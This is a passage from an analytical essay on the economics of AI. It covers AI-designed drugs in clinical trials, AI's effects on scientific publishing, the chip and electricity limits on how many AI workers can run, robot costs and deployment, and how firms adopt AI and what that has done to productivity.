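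Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a better test of that, because the company used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says it went from choosing the target to a candidate ready for safety studies in 18 months. In the table, the comparable steps take 4.5 years. Cutting three years from 13.5 makes the whole process about 1.3 times faster.

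In 2025, Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a randomised phase 2a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The results are encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years.

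Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial, Bilodeau reports. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted completed trials of such drugs in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of the 24 drugs in phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, four of ten did. If AI made no difference and each drug had the usual 34 per cent chance of success in phase 2, at least four of ten would still succeed 46 per cent of the time.

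One would expect this pattern if AI had so far improved molecules more than hypotheses, since phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe. But ten drugs are too few to be sure, and companies designed them with tools that are now several generations old. In September, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) wrote more bluntly in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that "rhetoric is no substitute for results". Most drugs designed with the models of 2026 will not have phase 3 results until the 2030s, unless trials become much faster.

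### More papers on fewer topics

AI could help individual scientists and still do little for science as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI and checked its classifications against experts' judgements. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

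The researchers also mapped the papers so that those on similar subjects were close together, and compared samples of equal size. Papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower than papers that did not. They also led to 22 per cent less interaction between later papers that cited the same work. A likely reason is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data, which draws scientists towards established questions.

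AI may not have caused all of the gains for individuals, since ambitious, well-funded scientists probably adopt new tools first. The narrowing was found in samples of the same size, so it does not show that science as a whole covers fewer topics. If AI leads to many more papers, the total range could still grow. Most of the papers also date from before chatbots and used older kinds of machine learning.

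*Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) argues more generally that producing papers is no longer what limits scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by many measures progress has stayed level or slowed. On this view, using AI to produce more papers would not remove the bottleneck. It could even slow progress, because researchers have limited attention and new ideas get lost among the rest.

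Their second concern is errors. Scientists who use machine learning often let information from the test data leak into the training data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan had found that this mistake affected hundreds of papers in 30 fields. Their third concern is that good predictions may remove the pressure to understand. Astronomers who believed that the Sun went around the Earth kept improving their predictions by adding more circles to their model. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that these astronomers might have kept the wrong theory for longer if they had had AI.

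One reply is that progress has slowed because ideas have become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling computer chip density took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If so, science needs far more research effort, and AI can supply it. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* is less hopeful, noting that the world has already added many researchers and that ideas will still face barriers to implementation.

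There is also evidence against the narrowing. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied about 2 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). After scientists started using language models, they posted between 24 and 89 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background. They also cited a more varied literature, including more books and newer, less-cited work. But the study also gives Kapoor and Narayanan some support. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it was a sign of a worse one, so reviewers lost a quick way of judging quality.

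The tollbooth argument is strongest for AI that only helps people write. It is weaker for AI that checks data, repeats analyses or finds faults in papers, because that work addresses the bottleneck directly. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) stress that AI's abilities in science are uneven and that using it well takes expertise. A laboratory that knows where a model is reliable could gain a great deal from it, while another laboratory using the same model could end up with papers full of errors.

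### What laboratories and trials would need

For AI to speed up experimental science as it has mathematics, researchers would have to connect it to much more than a chat window:

- *Instruments* need to accept commands from software and report when something goes wrong. Many laboratory machines come with closed programs that a person has to operate by hand. General-purpose robots might eventually work around this, but purpose-built equipment is available sooner.
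- *Data standards* have to cover failed experiments as well as successful ones. Journals publish few failures, so a model that learns from the literature sees mostly recipes that worked, often without details such as humidity or the supplier of a chemical.
- *Samples* have to exist and reach the laboratory. Tissue from patients with a rare disease may be scarce, and researchers need consent to use it.
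- *Trial capacity* has to grow with the number of promising drugs. Joseph Unger and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 7 per cent of American adults with cancer join a treatment trial. If AI produced ten times as many candidates and nothing else changed, most would wait in a queue. Finding eligible patients in hospital records is one of the jobs here that AI could speed up soonest.
- *Peer review* has to keep up with more papers of less obvious quality. Automatic checks of references, statistics and code could remove many bad submissions, but specialists would still have to judge cases like the A-Lab, where the measurements were real and the dispute was over what they meant.

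## Chips, electricity and robots

An AI that designs experiments or reviews contracts needs chips and electricity to run. If the world had enough of both for only a few thousand copies, even a very capable model would change little. Physical work also requires robots, or people willing to carry out the AI's instructions.

### How many AI workers could run at once

A rough estimate needs three numbers:

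AI workers = chips × tokens per second per chip / tokens per second per worker

One "AI worker" here means enough computing to match a person's pace on tasks that the model is able to do.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) covers the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data, then corrected the result using 111 test runs. In practice, chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed.

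How fast the chips could write depends heavily on how much text the model reads for every 1,000 tokens it writes. With 8,000 tokens of input, they could write 20 billion tokens a second, or about 5,900 per chip. With 25,000, they could write 6 billion a second, or about 1,800 per chip. With 128,000, they could write only 500 million a second, or about 150 per chip.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates the tokens needed per worker in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8 a second. The second uses the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 typically used on METR tasks that take a person an hour. Spread over that hour, this is 28 to 278 tokens a second. The table shows how many digital workers the 3.4 million chips could run under each assumption.

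| Tokens read per 1,000 written | At 8 tokens a second per worker | At 28 | At 278 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.4 billion | 720 million | 72 million |
| 25,000 | 720 million | 216 million | 22 million |
| 128,000 | 60 million | 18 million | 1.8 million |

A tenfold change in any of the three inputs changes the answer tenfold, and the table's extremes differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Agents read long files and reason at length, so the lower right of the table fits them best. But the bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI's calculation leaves out caching, which avoids much of the work of rereading. A reasonable working figure is 22 million. The number of tokens per worker is the most uncertain input, and *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum post on the same problem, also singles it out as poorly measured.

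Including the other 60 per cent of the world's computing power raises the total from 22 million workers to about 54 million, if those chips are equally good at inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and the same growth again would bring the total to about 250 million by late 2026. If developers use half of the chips for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, the rest could run about 125 million workers.

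Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, reached a similar scale by starting from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 to 2027, since every leading AI chip needs it. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that memory could support 33 to 171 million agents running the best models at the same time. An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, so they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million people working 40 hours each. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could match the hours of 8 billion people.

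These are hours of activity, which may produce much less than the same hours of human work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Estimates based on the brain imply far fewer AI workers. In 2025 OpenAI could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day for inference. Epoch AI notes that this is enough for only about 100,000 workers if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, OpenAI could run one worker at most. GPT-5 was already doing hour-long programming tasks with a tiny fraction of that computing power, which is strong evidence that office work does not require simulating a brain's full activity.

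### Electricity per worker

Nvidia rates its Blackwell chips at roughly 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that a data centre draws about twice its chips' rated power because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. The 3.4 million chips would therefore need about 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. That is about 400 watts for each of 22 million workers. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one worker costs 4 cents an hour.

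The difficulty is getting enough electricity; its price hardly matters. Running one AI worker for each of the 100 million American knowledge workers would take 40 gigawatts, or 8 to 9 per cent of the electricity the country uses. Running one for each of the world's roughly 3.6 billion employed people would take about two-fifths of the world's electricity. If each AI worker needed ten times as many tokens, this worldwide workforce would need about four times as much electricity as the world produces.

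Better chips could quickly reduce this power use. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system processed up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor when running coding agents. This is Nvidia's own best-case figure, but even a tenfold gain would cut the 400 watts to 40, about as much as a laptop uses.

### What limited expansion in 2026

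Money was not the main constraint. Carollo and colleagues report that American investment in data-centre buildings and equipment has risen sharply, and expect it to rise further as construction starts on projects already announced. Worldwide, AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That growth came from building data centres, and would have occurred whether or not the chips inside were useful.

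The supply of computing power has still grown more slowly than the use of AI. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that inference capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, including gains from more efficient chips, while token use has grown about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, demand would triple relative to supply every year, and even a tenfold surplus would disappear in about two years. Token counts overstate the pressure on chips if a growing share of tokens comes from small models. A shortage would also raise prices until some customers gave up or switched to cheaper models.

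**Chips and memory.** A leading AI chip uses advanced packaging to join processor dies to high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. They could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but can't get much more memory until manufacturers build new production lines.

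Epoch AI reports that the price of high-bandwidth memory rose steeply in early 2026 because demand had outgrown supply. By July, memory stocks had "hit rock bottom", according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). Carollo and colleagues found that higher prices for data centre inputs and software raised the overall American inflation rate. The cost of building AI therefore affected household budgets before AI had a clear effect on productivity.

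Shortages of this kind can ease. The consultancy McKinsey says that in 2023 buyers reportedly waited up to 11 months for a server with Nvidia's H100 chips, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had too little packaging capacity. TSMC expanded faster than it ever had, and electricity then became a more pressing problem.

**Grid connections.** McKinsey reports that a new American power plant typically takes about five years from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, compared with less than two in 2008. In October 2025 Microsoft said it had chips it could not use because it lacked data centre space with power. The problem is worse because 72 per cent of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so American grids have to supply most of the electricity.

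**Turbines.** A company can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating its own power, usually with natural gas. But GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for 80 gigawatts, which is four years of production at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026.

**Construction and local opposition.** Elon Musk's xAI said it built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory and mobile gas turbines. Few sites allow this, and local opposition is growing. McKinsey reports that in the first three months of 2026 opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion, as many projects as in all of 2025. In July New York became the first state to freeze permits for large data centres.

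The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and projected 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3 per cent. The share is higher in the United States, where a government report quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* put it at 4.4 per cent in 2023 and projected 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028.

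AI's electricity use would grow faster than the IEA forecasts if recent trends continued. During 2025 OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts and its computing power rose 4.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Each watt therefore supported about 1.4 times as much computing as a year earlier. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and its efficiency improves as fast as OpenAI's did, its electricity use will grow about 1.8-fold a year.

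The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, roughly twice as much as New York City. If demand grows 1.8-fold a year, it will reach about 110 gigawatts by the start of 2030. The IEA's forecast for all data centres, including those not used for AI, averages 108 gigawatts. So unless chips become efficient more quickly, either utilities will have to build much faster than the IEA expected or computing power will grow more slowly.

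### What a robot needs besides a model

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. When a mug starts to slip, a person feels it and tightens their grip before they have time to think. Many robots have simple grippers and rely mainly on cameras, which can't measure how hard a finger is pressing. The hand also often blocks their view of the point of contact.

Besides better hands, robots need data about contact, which is scarce. Language models can learn from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded the forces of folding shirts or plugging in cables. Robot companies have to collect this data, often by paying people to steer robots by remote control. In 2024, the company Physical Intelligence trained its first general model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data. A year later, Generalist AI reported using 270,000 hours. That is over ten times as long as a five-year-old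 has been awake, so robots need far more practice than children.

Deployed robots could supply much more data. A thousand robots each working 6,000 hours a year would record 6 million hours. But customers will buy robots only once they are useful, so developers have to pay for the early data themselves.

Speed conflicts with safety because a heavy robot arm moving quickly can kill. Factories therefore usually put fast industrial robots behind fences, or make them slow down when someone comes near. A humanoid robot on two legs may also fall on somebody if its power is cut, whereas a fixed arm would stop.

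Robots also wear out. The company Figure AI reported that the forearm, with its small motors and flexing cables, failed more often than any other part of its robots at a BMW factory. Repairing a robot's broken wrist takes a technician and a spare part, whereas an office agent that crashes can restart in seconds.

### The cost of an hour of robot work

A simple formula combines these factors:

cost per hour of work = [(price / lifetime + yearly upkeep) / hours used per year + electricity + supervision] / speed

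Speed is the robot's pace as a fraction of a person's. In an invented example, a robot costs $50,000, lasts four years and needs $10,000 of upkeep a year. It runs for 4,000 hours a year and uses 5 cents of electricity an hour. One person on $30 an hour supervises ten robots, which adds $3 an hour per robot. The robot then costs about $8.70 an hour to run. If it works at half a person's speed, matching an hour of human work costs about $17. The table changes one assumption at a time.

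| Change to the example | Cost of matching one hour of human work |
|---|---|
| None | $17 |
| Price and upkeep fall by 60% | $11 |
| The robot works as fast as a person | $9 |
| It lasts only one year | $36 |
| It runs for only 1,000 hours a year | $51 |
| It needs its own full-time supervisor | $71 |

Cheap robots already exist. The Chinese company Unitree launched its small G1 humanoid in 2024 at $16,000. But in this example, making the robot cheaper saves less than making it faster, and a robot that needs constant supervision costs more than the worker it replaces even if the hardware is free. Low utilisation is a problem in homes, where a robot may have only an hour or two of work a day. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot NEO in 2025, it planned for remote human operators to guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned.

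### Robots shipped and robots at work

Industrial robotics is a mature business. Most industrial robots are fixed arms that weld, paint and move parts. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new installations in 2024 and about 4.66 million robots in operation. The number in operation had grown by 9 per cent in a year, and at that rate it doubles every eight years. Most of these robots repeat a programmed motion, and engineers have to reprogram them when the product changes.

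Humanoid robots are much less common. The market research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Many went to laboratories, universities, entertainers and centres that collect training data, so the number doing paid work is much smaller.

The evidence of humanoid robots doing paid work comes from individual sites. Figure AI reported in November 2025 that its robots at BMW's factory in South Carolina had run for over 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, or about 72 parts an hour. Those hours equal about 31 weeks of full-time work for one person. The same month, Agility Robotics said its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. A person who took 20 seconds over each container would need about 14 full-time weeks to move that many. These deployments show that humanoids can do a commercial job for months, but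 the amount of work was tiny.

Robot models were improving faster than these totals suggest. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that learned from its own successes and mistakes as well as from human demonstrations. This training roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks and more than doubled the number of tasks it completed per hour. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home and assembled boxes for a factory. The results come from the developer and concern tasks the robot had practised. They are good evidence that robots can become reliable at a chosen job, but weaker evidence that one could be useful on its first day in an unfamiliar workshop.

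### From directing people to building robots

AI may be able to speed up physical production before good robots exist. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that production could speed up in three stages. AI would first direct human workers. Robots would then take over the physical work and build more robots. Eventually, very small machines would assemble products from the molecular scale upwards.

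In the opening stage, someone with no training could repair a machine while an AI watched through a camera and explained each step. *The industrial explosion* estimates that this could make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double, presumably as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. These three factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

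The estimate for better organisation is ambitious. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, plants near the top of the productivity range make about twice as much from the same inputs as plants near the bottom. Raising every American factory to the standard of the best would therefore increase output by less than a factor of two. In China and India the gap was more than fivefold, so there is more room for improvement there.

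Equipment would also limit the gains, since twice as many workers can't get twice as much steel from a furnace that is already full. American factories typically run at a little over three-quarters of their capacity, so running them at full capacity would raise output by about a third. Going much further would take more shifts, better processes or more machines.

For the second stage, Forethought estimates that with current physical technology and fully automated thinking, robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also estimates a doubling time of roughly a year, using standard data on American industry. Forethought estimates that the final stage could bring doubling times of days or weeks, but that estimate relies on comparisons with living cells and on extending past cost trends very far.

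A short calculation shows where a figure of one year can come from. Once robots do all the work, production depends on machines and buildings, and each year's output can go into making more of them. If *Y* is yearly output, *K* is the value of the equipment and *d* is the share that wears out each year, the stock grows at

g = Y/K − d

and doubles in 0.69/g years. The American economy has equipment, buildings and houses worth about three times its yearly output. If 5 per cent wears out each year, *g* is 0.28 and the doubling time is about two and a half years. Robots don't need houses, and they can use machines day and night. If each dollar of equipment produced 75 cents of output a year, *g* would be 0.70 and the stock would double in a year.

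That calculation reinvests everything. If people consumed half of the output, the doubling time would be about two years. It also treats a new factory as productive on the day someone pays for it. If construction takes *L* years, the growth rate falls to the value of *g* that satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

where *a* is the growth rate without the delay. With *a* at 0.69, a two-year delay lengthens the doubling time from one year to two, and a five-year delay, like the current wait for new American power plants, lengthens it to about three. Forethought recognises that factories are slow. It expects the industrial explosion to start later than an explosion in AI research and to proceed more slowly, because building a complex factory takes longer than training a model. Its estimate is that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms,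 as *The industrial explosion* explains.

### Wartime factories and materials

The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Output doubled every year on average, with 1940s technology and a shortage of workers. AI-directed industry should do at least as well for a single product that governments or investors badly want.

However, the country's total industrial output did not quite double over the same period. Manufacturers made more aircraft by taking factories, metal and workers from other products, including civilian cars, which they stopped making in 1942. Robots that reproduce themselves need the whole supply chain to grow, from mines to machine tools, and the wartime record contains no example of a whole economy doubling in a year.

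Conversion was also slow to start. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 and did not reach its peak rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944. Much of the delay came from training workers and redesigning parts for mass production. AI could shorten both by passing on skills instantly and testing designs in simulation.

Materials would matter later. If a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms, a billion of them would weigh 60 million tonnes, about 3 per cent of the steel the world makes in a year. The rare-earth magnets in their motors would be harder to supply. At 2 kilograms per robot, a billion robots would need 2 million tonnes of magnets, about eight years of current production, but 10 million robots would need less than a tenth of one year's production. China dominates the supply and has restricted exports. The IEA also expects a sizable copper shortfall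 by the mid-2030s, according to McKinsey. Mines often take more than a decade to open, partly because of permitting, which robot labour would not speed up.

The starting point may matter as much as the doubling time. Growing from the 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 to a billion takes about 16 doublings, which would last into the 2040s even at one doubling a year. If carmakers converted enough plants to build 10 million robots, as they once converted factories to build aircraft, fewer than seven doublings would remain.

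## Adoption by firms and regulated professions

A company can buy access to an AI model in minutes, but it may need years to change its work enough to benefit. American factories could similarly buy electric power from the early 1880s, but it did little for their productivity until the 1920s.

### Electric motors in old factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Long shafts wasted power through friction, so owners built compact factories with several storeys and placed machines where the shafts ran. The shafts kept turning even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole building.

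Many early buyers of electric motors saved some fuel by replacing the steam engine with one big motor, but kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came once engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories with lighter roofs and better lighting, and arrange the machines in the order the work was done.

In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not pass half until about 1920. In the decade that followed, annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher than in the decade before. According to David, the spread of electric motors could account for roughly half of that increase.

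The owners who waited to switch to electricity were acting reasonably, because a steam-powered mill with many years of life left was often still worth running and electricity was expensive at first. New and fast-growing industries switched earliest because they were building new factories anyway.

Carollo and colleagues expect something similar with AI. According to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese summary of their paper, they think broad productivity gains may require firms to use AI in their core production, redesign their organisations and pay for training. Giving employees access to AI tools may achieve little by itself.

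### Investment missing from the accounts

Reorganisation can make a firm look less productive at first and more productive later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), named after the shape of measured productivity plotted over time.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and instead redesign procedures, organise data and train their colleagues. This work is worth as much as their old work, but the accounts don't record it as an asset. From the third year, all 100 make goods again, and the new procedures raise output by 4 per cent.

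| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Everything produced | Recorded output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | $0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | $10.4 million | $0 | $10.4 million | $104,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 per cent and then jumps by 16 per cent, although the workers produced as much as ever in the first two years and the lasting gain is 4 per cent. That gain is a return of $400,000 a year on an investment of $2 million, but official statistics leave out the investment, so the gain appears to be free.

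Hidden investment can be large across a whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the portion connected with computer hardware and software would have put American total factor productivity 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017.

The J-curve can also be used to excuse any disappointing figure. It predicts later gains only for firms that are investing in new ways of working, and most firms that use AI use it narrowly. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Firms that used it more widely, and spent more on adapting their operations, tended to perform better. However, successful firms also have more money to spend on AI, so the correlation does not establish that AI caused their success.

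### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect any transformation by AI to take decades, as it did with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" technologies. *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed commentary on their essay, sets out what they think limits the speed of each stage:

- *Invention* depends on feedback from use, which is slow to collect for tasks such as driving. Test scores can also exaggerate progress. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, which measures legal knowledge much better than it measures the ability to practise law.
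- *Innovation*, or building products, requires reliability as well as capability. Developers also lack information that firms keep secret or have never written down, including how each workplace does things.
- *Adoption* takes time because people have to change their habits and learn what a tool gets wrong. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.
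- *Adaptation* means changing organisations, laws and professional norms, which few people can do alone.

The stages also delay one another. If developers need experience from hospitals to build a better medical model, they can't start the next version until hospitals have used the current one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising AI throughout, because poorly controlled systems would make too many expensive mistakes.

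Part of their thesis is a recommendation that safety rules should slow some uses of AI. A government or company that ignored this advice could adopt AI faster than they predict without proving them wrong about the technology.

### The case for faster adoption

Electricity companies had to string wires and sell motors, but AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. A developer can also give millions of customers a better model on the same day. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, therefore compares AI to smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread within years. This is a good objection to the comparison with electricity's physical network, but a weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about habits, since people can have a tool on their phones and rarely open it.

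AI may also learn a job without anyone redesigning the job around it. A model can read in minutes the manuals, old emails and past cases that new employees spend months reading. Cheap AI workers would also give firms a strong reason to record more of what their staff know. Documents still leave gaps, such as which official rules everyone ignores, and these gaps may partly explain why models fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's tasks.

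The strongest reply is that AI can do some of the integration itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI products still need a great deal of hand-written software, citing the roughly one million lines of code around a social media recommendation system. According to the LessWrong reply, models now write such code, and the coding agent Claude Code wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. Unlike a steam engine, which could not redesign a factory, an agent can connect a model to a firm's database, convert old files and draft the training material.

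This speeds up the software work of integration, but people still have to make the decisions. Suppose a project needs seven months of software work and five months to agree on access to data, new duties and who is responsible for mistakes. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the project takes 5.7 months instead of twelve. Further progress in coding could save at most another 0.7 months.

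New firms could avoid much of this by organising themselves around AI from the start, as new factories did with electric motors. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that early adopters might then outcompete cautious rivals. But new American firms employ only about 2 per cent of workers in their first year. To spread AI quickly, they would have to grow far faster than start-ups usually do, or compete strongly enough to make established firms change.

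The two sides disagree less about timing than their titles suggest. The LessWrong reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It mainly objects that a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. The industrial revolution took many decades, so AI could be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still be transformative.

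### Why surveys of AI use disagree

Estimates of the share of American firms and workers using AI range from about a tenth to more than three-quarters, depending on what the survey counts.

| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | To 1 November 2026 |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
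| Firms among Ramp's customers that paid for AI that month | 56% | September 2026 |
| Workers whose firm has adopted AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers who used it every day in the past week | 12% | November 2025 |

The Census Bureau's figure, the first in the table, is the best estimate of AI use by firms. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows it rising from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029, though new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

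Changes to the survey question make longer comparisons unreliable. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", which excluded much office work. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the survey then asked about use in any business function, and that since 19 October 2026 it has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with a presidential order. The next result was slightly lower, at 24.2 per cent, and the one after that was 25.0 per cent, so the new term seems to have had little effect.

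Firm size explains part of the disagreement. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms but employ 56 per cent of workers. They also have the highest rate of AI use, at 40.7 per cent in Willison's October figures, compared with 21 to 24 per cent for firms with fewer than 50 employees. Weighting these rates by employment instead of counting every firm equally raises the overall adoption rate from 23 to 34 per cent.

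Allen thought such differences in what the surveys count and whom they sample probably explained most of the gap between 18 per cent of firms and the 78 per cent reported by executives in late 2025. The Census Bureau's later working paper suggests otherwise, because weighting the Bureau's results by employment raised the figure only to 32 per cent, closing less than a quarter of the gap. Most of the rest must come from other differences, such as how each survey words its questions. Executives may also know about more uses, or feel pressure to report them.

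Payment data have different weaknesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that a firm can pay for a subscription that its staff rarely use. Ramp's customers may also differ from other firms.

Most of these measures also leave out how much people use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

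### Productivity so far

Widespread use of AI can have only a small effect on productivity. If 41 per cent of workers used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, it would be involved in 1.5 per cent of all work hours. If it made people 25 per cent more productive in those hours, total output per hour would rise by about 0.4 per cent. This gain would be hard to detect if it were spread over several years, because productivity growth often varies by more than a percentage point from year to year.

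Executives' reports are consistent with this. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that American executives did report positive effects, mostly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs, but that measured gains were smaller than those they perceived.

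American productivity growth has risen in recent years, and economists disagree about why. In March 2026, Imas argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised national figures were starting to show gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to causes that came before generative AI spread. Their timing argument is stronger for the early part of the rise, since AI cannot have caused growth that preceded its use, but it does not rule out a growing contribution from AI since then.

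Effects on jobs are clearer in particular groups than in total employment. According to 金融界's summary, a study cited by Carollo and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers. The fall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. In the Census Bureau's working paper, only 2 per cent of firms reported that AI had led them to employ fewer people.

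### Trials with software developers

Software should be one of the first places to look for large gains, because developers adopted AI early and agents are good at programming. METR tested this in 2025 by asking 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly deciding whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

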